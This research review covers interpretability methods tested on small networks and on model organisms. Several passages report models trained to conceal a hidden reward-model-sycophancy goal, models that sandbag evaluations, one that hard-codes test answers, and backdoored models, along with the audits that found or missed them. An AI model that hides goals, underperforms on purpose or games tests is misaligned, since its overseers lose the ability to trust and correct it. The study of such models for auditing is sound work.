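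One toy model has also become weaker evidence for computation in superposition. It appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces its advantage to a noisy residual stream that unintentionally mixed the inputs. When the researchers removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value network remains a limited example of computation in superposition.

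More direct evidence for superposition in the stream comes from *interference weights*, connections that exist only because features share dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found them by reexamining the original toy model through the product *W*ᵀ*W*, which describes how strongly each input feature affects each output. The network only has to copy its features, so ideally each feature would connect only to itself. In the pentagon, however, the overlaps between directions also connect every feature to the other four.

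Olah and colleagues trained a network with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice, from different random starting points. The useful connections were strong both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. They had seen a similar pattern in the one-layer transformer from 2023, but couldn't be certain which of its connections were useful.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, then identified such weights in a trained transformer. It has one layer, 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The direct connection from one token to another is

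weight(*a* → *b*) = (output direction of *b*) · (input vector of *a*)

There are about 16.8 million such connections, but the two tables of vectors that determine them contain only about 2.1 million numbers. The model can't set every connection independently, so some have to be side effects of others.

For example, when the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the token "E" should follow "IN", but the strongest direct connection from "IN" leads to "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection can only make predictions worse. The model does well anyway because other paths outweigh it. The direct path, the attention heads and the MLP each give their highest score to a different wrong token, but "E" is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three.

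This example confirms a specific consequence of the toy model in a real but tiny language model. It involves only tokens and the residual stream, so neither the debate about neurons nor the faults of SAEs affect it.

Turner and colleagues wanted to remove the interference and read what was left like a program. They wrote out all the connections between tokens, positions, MLP features and outputs, about 331 million, and estimated how much each one affected the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01. But a connection's size did not reliably indicate its importance, and helpful and harmful connections were mixed in the middle of the range.

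The result was still much too large to be a short program. In a random sample, 47.6% of the connections helped the model on average. Preserving 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of the connections, or 8 million, in a model with only 2.9 million parameters. The researchers suspect that they need better units than tokens and SAE-like features, perhaps ones that group tokens by language or part of speech. Their most accurate measure requires switching off connections one at a time and checking the loss over a huge amount of text, which takes a lot of compute even for this model and is impractical for a frontier model.

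## Small networks as tests of interpretability methods

Disputes about SAEs and neurons are hard to settle partly because nobody has a correct list of a language model's features to check results against. Researchers can sometimes set up a small network so that they know the right answer, then use it to test a method. The network has to resemble a language model only in the ways that affect the method, and needn't compute anything a language model computes. These tests have exposed faults in several methods and explanations that had looked sound, and in one case researchers had misunderstood the test network itself.

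### Programs compiled into weights

Tracr, the compiler that produced the letter-counting network, takes programs written in a language called RASP. One type of instruction changes each item in a sequence separately, and Tracr turns it into an MLP. The other type selects items from certain positions and averages them, and it becomes an attention head. Tracr then assigns these blocks to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.

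A sorting program, for example, first counts how many numbers in the input are smaller than each number. For 30, 10, 20, the counts are 2, 0 and 1. These are the numbers' positions in the sorted list, counting from zero, so an attention head can then move each number to its place. The compiled network stores the counts in dimensions that hold nothing else.

Lindner and colleagues regard tests on compiled networks as only a "minimum bar" for a method, because these networks are laid out so neatly. RASP also cannot express a common kind of computation in language models, in which many parts each make some tokens slightly more or less likely.

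To make the networks more realistic, the researchers trained a matrix to compress the residual stream and left all other weights unchanged. The letter-counting network worked as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. With 8, it mostly kept separate dimensions for the variables it needed, dropped the letters that didn't matter, and stored the positions in overlapping directions, much as the toy model of superposition would suggest.

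Compressing the sorting network caused more trouble. It still sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The original network stored position 2 as a list with a 1 in the third place, (0, 0, 1), while the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number. Although only the way the network stored its variables had changed, the researchers could no longer use the program as an exact answer key.

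### Training a network to hold a known circuit

*InterpBench* gets realistic weights in a different way, by training each network using interventions to keep it close to its intended circuit. It has 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 follow compiled programs, and the other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2.

For example, given "x, a, c, x", the letter-counting program marks the letters 1, 0, 0, 1 and, at the last position, outputs the share of letters marked 1, which is one half. For "a, a, c, x", the marks are 0, 0, 0, 1. If we run the program on the first input but insert the marks from the second, the output changes to one quarter. Training rewards the network for also outputting one quarter when we make the same swap in the part of the network that is supposed to hold the marks.

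This isn't enough, because other parts of the network may also contribute to the answer. The researchers therefore made the same kind of swap in parts outside the intended circuit and penalised the network if its output changed. Without this penalty, those parts still substantially affected the output.

They then tested five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random connection inside the circuit above a random one outside it.

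| Method | How it looks for the circuit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Intervenes on connections to see which affect the output | Among the best |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients at ten points | No significant difference from ACDC |
| Subnetwork probing of connections | Learns which connections to keep | Close third |
| Subnetwork probing of parts | Learns which heads and MLPs to keep | Clearly worse than ACDC |
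| Edge attribution patching | Estimates each connection's effect from a single gradient | Poor |

An earlier comparison found little difference between ACDC and subnetwork probing. However, it relied mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand. These may have been incomplete, so the comparison could have penalized a method for correctly finding parts of a circuit that people had missed.

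The ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the test networks. A gradient measures how much the output responds to a tiny change, and gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every intervention test. Such small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. *InterpBench* argues that a method that can't find the circuit in these networks won't give faithful results in the largest language models. But a method that fails because of unusually small gradients might do better in an ordinary network.

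The ground-truth circuits in *InterpBench* are also imperfect. When the researchers replaced a part's activity with its average, only parts of the intended circuit mattered, but parts outside it also mattered when they used zero instead. Many researchers consider the zero test unreliable because a network may never produce zeros in normal use, but *InterpBench* acknowledges that its circuits may not be entirely accurate.

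### Board games as a check on SAEs

*InterpBench* didn't test SAEs, because each of its networks does one simple task and so has too few features to need superposition. Networks trained on board games are better suited to testing SAEs. A chess or Othello board has 64 squares, and a short program can list what is on each one. Researchers can then count how many of these facts an SAE's features pick out. Karvonen and colleagues relied on this knowledge of the board to compare trained and random chess networks.

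The list of squares still reflects what people consider important about a position. Othello-GPT represents discs as "mine" or "yours", so a test for black and white features could give a low score to an SAE that correctly found what the network represents. Low scores are therefore harder to interpret than high ones, though even a high score only covers the features people listed.

### Explanations that fail on new data

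Most explanations of a network simplify it. For example, researchers keep only the few directions in which its activity varies most, then check that the simplified network gives the same answers. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) asked whether the answers would also match on inputs unlike those used to make the simplification.

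Researchers trained two-layer transformers to close brackets. There were 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep, and the networks had to choose the right type of closing bracket long after the opening one. In "( [ ] { } )", the last bracket must match the first, despite the two pairs between them. The networks appeared to use a sensible algorithm, in which the first layer computed each position's nesting depth and the second used this to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

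The researchers simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only four dimensions. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Someone who trusted the simplified version would have expected the original to generalise much worse than it did.

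Another simplification erred in the opposite direction, hiding some of the original model's weakness. It made the second layer attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention, and it matched the original well on new arrangements. But on brackets nested more deeply than in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the directions with the most variation capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even. These facts are often enough for familiar inputs. Finer distinctions vary less, so a simplification drops them, but the network needs them for unfamiliar inputs. Including more unusual examples when choosing the directions might help, though it wouldn't recover a feature that is important but only weakly represented.

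They found a similar gap in four-layer networks that predicted the next character of computer code. The networks had seen only Java, and simplified versions matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gaps occurred when a network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head, which looked like an induction head, reduced agreement with the original network on such words to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so new data don't always cause the problem.

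This failure can't arise in modular addition, where researchers can check an explanation on every possible input. A language model will always receive text that nobody used to test the explanation. Friedman and colleagues studied only small networks and simplified one part at a time, so we can't infer from their figures how large the gap is in a language model. Their experiments are a good reason to test any explanation on a different kind of text from the kind researchers used to develop it.

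### One hundred functions from fifty neurons

In 2025, researchers introduced a method called parameter decomposition and built several toy models to test it. One was a network with 50 neurons that appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions, one for each of its inputs. If it had really computed in superposition, it would have been a demanding test of the method.

The claim rested on a comparison with a simple alternative, in which the network computes 50 of the functions exactly and outputs zero for the rest. An active input is uniform between −1 and 1, and its ReLU is zero when it is negative. The average squared error from ignoring such an input is therefore

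½ × ∫₀¹ *x*² d*x* = 1/6

Ignoring half of the inputs gives an average of 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network did better and treated all 100 inputs alike.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to the way the task was set up. The network had to output *x* + ReLU(*x*). A residual connection was meant to supply the *x*, so that the neurons would have to add only the ReLUs. But the network first wrote the 100 inputs into a space of 1,000 dimensions along random directions, then read them back along the same directions. These directions overlap slightly, so the connection returned *Ex* instead of *x*, where the matrix *E* mixes a little of each input into the others. The neurons had to make up the difference. Their real target was

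ReLU(*x*) + *Mx*, where *Mx* = *x* − *Ex*

In effect, the training labels contained an unintended mixture of the inputs, which let the network reduce its error without computing more than 50 ReLUs. The neurons' weights lay mostly along the 50 strongest directions of *M*.

The original researchers had thought that the residual connection merely helped training. The follow-up tested this in two ways. When the follow-up researchers made *M* smaller, the network's advantage shrank almost in proportion, and it disappeared when *M* was zero. They also trained a network with the mixture and then continued training it without the mixture. If the mixture had only helped the network find a clever solution, that solution should have survived, but the error immediately rose to at least the level of the simple alternative. These results are strong evidence against the original interpretation, though the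 follow-up researchers still couldn't fully explain how the network worked.

In this toy model, researchers knew exactly which functions the network was meant to compute, but not the mechanism it used. If an interpretability method had returned 100 separate ReLU computations, the result would have matched their expectations, and they might have counted it as a success.

One reader of the follow-up suggested that squared error was the wrong objective because it doesn't penalize large errors enough. In July 2026, researchers removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. Ignoring an input entirely then carried too large a penalty, and the network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Each input used its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron was shared among several inputs. This network does seem to compute in superposition,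 and because researchers have worked out most of its mechanism, they can now use it as originally intended, to test interpretability methods.

### Taking parameters apart

The method that the toy was meant to test writes each of a network's weight matrices as a sum of simple components:

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each component reads from one direction, *v*, and writes to another, *u*. The components are trained to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) presents this approach as a possible solution to feature splitting in larger SAEs. The first version required too much compute for anything but very small networks. The 2025 version required less, but nobody applied it to a complete language model.

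In May 2026, Braun and colleagues applied a further version of the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They found 9,972 components in regular use, with an average of 205 mattering for any one token. When they allowed up to four times as many components as in their main experiment, the extra ones went unused, so the method did seem to avoid splitting components. Most components that determine where attention goes were spread over several attention heads, which suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit to study.

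Braun and colleagues' most important change was a stricter test of which components the model needs. Suppose one component raises the model's score for the word "his" by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unnecessary in an ordinary ablation. Removing only the second could change the model's answer. The team therefore trained an adversary to search for the most damaging way to remove, fully or partly, the components labeled unimportant in an explanation.

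The researchers applied this test to "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. When they removed all but six components, the probability rose to 0.895. The six also suggested a clear explanation, in which some carried the information that a princess is female and others responded to the verb "lost". But when the adversary chose what to remove, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

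A search that accounted for the adversary kept 150 components, but the adversary could still reduce the probability to 0.443. The larger circuit presumably includes parts, missing from the six-component explanation, that suppress other predictions. The six components can produce the right word, but they don't explain why the full model produces it with all its other parts present.

Braun and colleagues think this casts doubt on most other methods of finding circuits, because they rarely use an adversary. The doubt seems justified when a small circuit gives the right answer with *more* confidence than the whole model, as it does here. It is less clear how strong the adversary should be. After 20 rounds of searching, their adversary changed the model's predictions only moderately, but after 160 it wrecked them. The researchers argue that complete resistance to the adversary isn't desirable.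 Without an agreed limit on the adversary's strength, the size of a circuit depends partly on the strength each researcher chooses.

The components also leave out much of what the model learned. With only the important components active, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 8% to 12% of its training. This still compares well with the 10% reported for an SAE that replaced just one layer of GPT-4.

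They consider the method more or less ready for models that people care about. One reader objected that the method depends on each component mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits most relevant to safety might be in constant use. Someone conceded in reply that the method would have trouble separating several circuits that are all active on every token. Success on toy models and one small language model doesn't resolve this objection, because a frontier model may contain many such circuits.

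### Proofs about small networks

Researchers can also judge an explanation without knowing the network's mechanism in advance, by checking how well it accounts for something measurable, such as the network's accuracy. Wu and colleagues did this with networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. Running such a network on all 14,400 possible pairs of reorderings gives its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works.

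Wu and colleagues instead used their explanation to prove, with less computation, that accuracy was at least a certain level. Such a proof has to allow for the worst case wherever the explanation leaves something out, so an incomplete explanation gives a weak guarantee. The test could therefore distinguish their account from the two earlier ones, which ablations had seemed to support well. Their account still fell short for more than half of the networks, so either the explanation or the proof was missing something in those cases.

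### AlgZoo and the second-largest number

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, looks for a best estimate of a network's accuracy instead of a guaranteed minimum. To test this approach, Hilton (2026) published *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

Many of the networks find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, 0.9, the answer is the fourth position. The networks are recurrent, which means they read one number at a time and update a set of *d* hidden values after each:

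new *h* = ReLU(*A* *h* + *B* *x*)

Here *h* is the list of hidden values, which starts at zero, and *x* is the next number. After the last number, the network multiplies *h* by a third matrix, *C*, to get a score for each of the *n* positions. *B* has *d* entries, *A* has *d* × *d*, and *C* has *n* × *d*. ARC has studied three of these networks closely:

| Hidden values (*d*) | Length of list (*n*) | Parameters | Accuracy | How well ARC understands it |
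|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | About 99.99% | Fully |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | Partly |

ARC tests whether someone understands a network by whether they can produce a good *mechanistic estimate*, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its weights without running it on examples. A poor estimate is easy to produce. If the network has ten positions to choose from, one could guess 10% without looking at it. Hilton describes two ways to judge whether an estimate is good.

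One is to compare it with random sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's true accuracy is *p*, testing it on *N* random lists gives an estimate with an average squared error of

*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*

Running the 432-parameter network on 10,000 lists gives an estimate with a typical error of 0.2 percentage points, or a squared error of about 0.0000045. A mechanistic estimate that uses the same amount of computation should be at least that close. ARC would consider achieving this a major breakthrough for this network.

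The other, stricter way is *surprise accounting*. It measures surprise in bits, where an event with probability *q* has −log₂ *q* bits. If an explanation depends on eight weights all having the right sign, and each was equally likely to have the wrong one, this coincidence counts as 8 bits. The total also includes any surprise about the network's accuracy that remains after the explanation. ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting it, which roughly means that training can account for all the coincidence in the explanation.

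The ten-parameter network meets this standard. Its behaviour divides into a few regions, and within each one the difference between its two scores is a weighted difference of the two inputs. In the regions that matter, the two weights are almost equal, so the network is wrong only when the two inputs are extremely close. This explanation takes roughly 40 bits and predicts the network's error rate of about 1 in 13,000.

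The same approach fails for larger networks because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An explanation that covers each region separately then contains far more surprise than the weights could hold. For the 32-parameter network, ARC reduced the work by using approximate symmetries between regions.

In the 432-parameter network, the researchers found some recognisable parts. Two hidden values together track the largest number so far, and others track the largest number when one recent entry is left out. These quantities suit the task, because the second-largest number is the largest one left after the true largest is removed. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, though it needs 22 hidden values instead of 16. But the researchers couldn't use what they knew about the trained network to estimate its accuracy well. One reader later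 fitted a simple formula to part of the network's activity that explained 99.2% of the variation, but still had only a partial account of how the weights produced that activity.

This analysis names features and gives a plausible algorithm, so it might pass as successful by the field's usual standards. ARC's test is harder to satisfy because an explanation must also account for the 4.7% of lists that the network gets wrong, and a description of the intended algorithm doesn't predict those errors. The demand is reasonable because rare failures are often what safety researchers most want to predict, although a much less complete explanation may be enough for other purposes, such as finding out which facts a model used for one answer.

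Hilton argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complicated networks, compared with partly understanding enormous ones. Language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should be able to explain a network that does only this. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026), a talk given at the end of August, Hilton still described these small networks as uninterpreted.

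## Full-sized models with planted behaviours

ARC's experience suggests that understanding even very small networks completely could take a long time. Model organisms, the language models with planted behaviours or goals, are a different compromise. The ground truth covers only what the model does, but the model can be as large as researchers can afford to train.

Investigators have found many planted behaviours, often without looking inside the model. Tools that read internal activity have worked very well on some of these models and poorly on others. Much of the difference comes from how researchers planted the behaviour, so it is hard to predict how well the tools would work on a behaviour that arose in ordinary training.

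### A hidden goal and four teams

In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game, a blind test in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and other groups look for it. They planted a goal called reward-model sycophancy in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. The altered Haiku tried to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when this was bad for the user.

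*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. It began with synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

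Investigators therefore had to explain the model's odd habits as well as find them. If they noticed that it put chocolate in an omelette recipe, for example, they still had to work out why.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game, and Szablewski and colleagues report that teams identified the goal by inspecting active features. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that earlier successes with this organism relied crucially on access to its training data. That data included the documents about the invented paper, so searching it made the task much easier than working from the model alone.

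### Repeating the game with AI agents

People can't play such a game again once they know the answer, so Bricken and colleagues (2025) gave the same organism to AI agents. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the organism's own data but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The first SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

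Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a tool that doesn't need this data, called a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models. One turns a vector of internal activity *h* into a short text, and the other turns the text back into a vector *h′*. Training minimises the average of

|*h* − *h′*|²

so the text has to preserve as much of the information in the vector as possible. Nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or true. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries of ordinary passages, and the texts stayed readable. They still contain false details. Given a passage about a dynasty, for example, the tool might name a king whom the passage never mentions.

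With this tool, agents could find the hidden goal without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the organism to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then found texts describing this as a known bias of reward models. An SAE trained on similar general text had features for individual habits but none for the idea that connected them, and it didn't reliably help.

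However, the model that writes the texts started as a copy of the organism, so its description of the invented paper may come from information it inherited from the organism rather than from the activity. The activity probably mattered too, because versions of the tool that read a later layer named individual biases but never mentioned reward models. The difference may not matter to an auditor, but it matters to anyone using the result as evidence that the tool reads activity accurately.

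Agents that could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented paper, did better than agents that could also search the later training data. The second group seemed to assume that the problem came from later training, and mostly searched that data.

### Fifty-six models and fourteen behaviours

Tests on a single model organism can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained two versions of the model on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. In each pair, they used a weaker method to train one version not to admit to the behaviour and a stronger method for the other.

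An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, which is a fairly lenient rule. These are some of the overall results:

| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Messages that the model wrote in the user's place | 53.2% |
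| Replies that the model had to begin with given words | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from a standard set of tests for misbehaviour | 30.9% |
| Replies from a model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts for the agent, and none of them examines the model's internals. The same three techniques gave no improvement when the agent had to write its own prompts. The agent never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering towards honesty made results worse because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

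Tools that read or change internal activity helped with only some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admitting their planted behaviours. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for models trained on conversations. Researchers using a benchmark with only the first kind of model would have overestimated how much these tools help.

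One model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI, but only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in one of 16 runs by conversation alone and in eight when it also had an SAE. The SAE's features for AI governance suggested what to ask about. With two of the best tools from the table, the agent succeeded in 15 runs each. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing the answers to the tests into its code. The agent saw SAE features for the format of such problems, but it asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

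### A game with innocent models

Investigators can also be too suspicious. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this with five models. Two of them sandbagged, meaning they did worse than they could on certain tests. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits that might cause false alarms. Marks and colleagues' game had no such decoys.

The investigators first had 160 person-hours to question the models, study transcripts and apply probes. They classified one model correctly, missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised some false alarms, and the investigators struggled to tell which warnings to trust.

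In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the investigators could also retrain the models. Training on a single correct example of the task restored the sandbaggers' full performance, which exposed the one they had missed earlier. But some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, and the investigators still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than the average from flipping a coin for each. One team and five models are too few to show much about how often such audits would fail, but the result shows that removing this kind of underperformance can be easier than proving it was there.

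### Traces on unrelated text

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this leaves traces throughout the model's activations, even on text unrelated to the behaviour.

They gave the same 10,000 passages of ordinary web text to each model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they then calculated

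*δ* = average of (*h*_after − *h*_before)

where *h* is the residual stream in the middle layer. They converted *δ* into the tokens it most resembled and also added it to the model's activity as a steering vector. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the tokens included "culinary", and a steered request for a joke produced a cake recipe. Across 33 organisms, based on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, 20% to 80% of the top tokens were relevant to the training data.

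The researchers then asked an AI agent to work out what each organism had learned. A second model graded the agent's answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had found the general subject, and higher grades required specific details.

| Information from *δ* | Questions allowed | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
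| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

An agent that never spoke to the organism thus did much better than one that could ask it 50 questions. The method would probably do worse on natural behaviours. When Minder and colleagues applied it to broad training of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant, they found little or no trace. They also compared some organisms with versions from before chat training, so *δ* included the effects of both kinds of training. The agent did about as well as before, which suggests that the effects of the narrow training had drowned out those of the much broader chat training.

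Their explanation is overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by leaning towards cakes all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, they put the original model's activity back along the direction of *δ* and left everything else alone. If *u* is that direction scaled to length 1, the new activity is

*h*_after − (*u* · (*h*_after − *h*_before)) *u*

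This made all three tested models worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant lean was a side effect of narrow training. In the third, replacing unrelated directions disturbed the model about as much, so the result on ordinary text was unclear.

### Mixing in ordinary data

If narrow data cause the traces, broader data should weaken them. Minder and colleagues tested this by adding ordinary web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Even 4,000 added passages reduced the traces considerably, and when the amounts of web text and fine-tuning data were equal, the agent's average score never exceeded 2. The added text also made all three models learn the false facts less well, though the effect was milder in two of them. To make model organisms more realistic, Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated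 data as possible without losing the intended behaviour.

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training set doesn't reliably make a planted habit harder to detect. They trained several models to have each habit, some of them on equal parts relevant and unrelated data, and matched the models for how often they showed it. They then examined the models with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. In eight comparisons, mixing made the habit substantially harder to detect in two and easier in two, and made little difference in four.

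The studies may conflict because they used different tools. Some of the reduction in the earlier study may also have come from weaker behaviour, since mixing had made the false facts less firmly learned. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this, unlike the earlier study.

They also planted habits more realistically, by working them into the data for one of the model's ordinary post-training stages. The oracles identified the habit in these versions 10.8% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% across all the versions the researchers had trained directly. The models were small and the habits harmless, but this is the most direct evidence that standard organisms make interpretability tools look better than they are.

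The tools also worked better when they could compare an organism with a version of the same model that lacked the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues note that many frontier models have no such natural counterpart. A developer has earlier versions of its own model, but these differ from the final one in many ways besides the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

### Looking neuron by neuron

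In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap looked for planted behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Unlike an SAE or a probe, this method needs no extra training or labelled examples.

The study covered three kinds of model organism. Some had backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad advice or similar data. The third kind had picked up a preference from seemingly unrelated data. For example, a model trained on lists of numbers might come to favour cats. The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviours and helped an auditor find behaviours it didn't know about.

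Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had after pretraining. This is mildly encouraging for using model organisms, because a planted behaviour built from the model's existing parts is less artificial than one built from new machinery. But ordinary training might combine those parts differently, and the method, like the work on traces, depends on a comparison with the original model.

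They applied the same approach to public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Testing these models is closer to a real audit than testing the organisms, because the people who trained them were trying to remove the knowledge, not set a puzzle for investigators.

### Can planted behaviours stand in for natural ones?

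Model organisms are useful because they let researchers count an auditor's mistakes in a model of realistic size. Researchers could tell that steering towards honesty produced false confessions, and that investigators had wrongly flagged three models, only because they already knew the correct answers. A toy model that adds numbers can't be used to test for concealed goals because it has none.

*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) gives the main reason to doubt model organisms made by narrow training. Such training leaves most of a model's behaviour outside the training objective, so it can cause strange side effects that broader training would correct. The paper also gives three reasons not to dismiss these models. Companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data, so some models in use are made this way. The later training of frontier models is probably also much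 narrower than pretraining. And a future model that schemed against its developers might show signs of this even in unrelated contexts, as the organisms do with their planted behaviours.

Planted behaviours aren't always easier to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that came to sandbag by itself might reveal its strategy in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to resist the investigators. A tool that fails to find a planted behaviour could therefore still find a natural one, but repeated failures on planted behaviours that other tools can find are a good reason to distrust it.

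Sheshadri et al. and Szablewski et al. both recommend testing each tool on model organisms made in many different ways, since nobody knows which way most resembles ordinary training. This guards against tools that exploit the quirks of one method, but it can't help with a flaw that all the methods share. One possible shared flaw is that in nearly all these organisms, someone chose the behaviour first and then selected data to produce it.

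Researchers can occasionally check an explanation of a behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder, the texts it produced suggested that the model was fixated on the user's first language being Russian. This led them to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language. The mistake was easy to recognise once they found it, and they had the training data to search. If a hidden goal emerged gradually from millions of ordinary examples, there might be no faulty examples to find.

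## The dispute over how much small models can tell

Researchers give three main reasons to expect a finding from a small network to hold in a frontier model. The two networks share a basic design, training pushes them towards the same abilities, and neural networks may tend to arrive at similar solutions. These reasons support some claims much better than others. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain networks completely, the goal that made toy models so attractive.

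### Design, training and similar solutions

A transformer's design limits what it can compute. An attention-only transformer with one layer can't do induction, however long it is trained. Larger models can do everything this one can and much else, including induction, so a shared design shows only that a large model could use a mechanism found in a small one. Details of the design also affect which mechanism a network learns. In modular addition, the strength of attention determined whether networks learned the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm.

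Similar training is a better reason to expect large models to work like small ones. Copying repeated text helps a model of any size predict the next token, and when Şahin and colleagues stopped training a model on tokens that copying could predict, very few strong induction heads formed. But this reason applies only to toy models that learn from ordinary text, as the two-layer models with induction heads did. GPT-2-XL showed strong short waves when it was pretrained on general text, but not when the same design was trained only on addition. Larger models may also have better ways to do the same job, as the function-vector heads suggest.

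The universality hypothesis holds that networks arrive at similar solutions. Sean Trott's *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* quotes Olah and colleagues, who explained in 2020 why it matters. If the hypothesis is true in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look for them in every model. If it is mostly false, they would have to study a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year". The experiments with groups found mixed evidence for the hypothesis, even among small networks trained on the same task.

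The related Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) predicts that models become more alike as they get larger and learn from more data. If so, researchers could more easily apply findings from one large model to another. Findings from toy models would be less likely to carry over, because the smallest networks would be the least typical.

### Five ways for mechanisms to match

Before asking whether two models share a mechanism, researchers have to decide what would count as the same one. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence, which induction heads can illustrate:

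| Correspondence | What the mechanisms share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Both heads copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token |
| Developmental | When they appear in training | Both appear after a few billion tokens |
| Positional | Where they are in the network | Both are at a similar relative depth |
| Relational | How they work with other parts | Both rely on a previous-token head |
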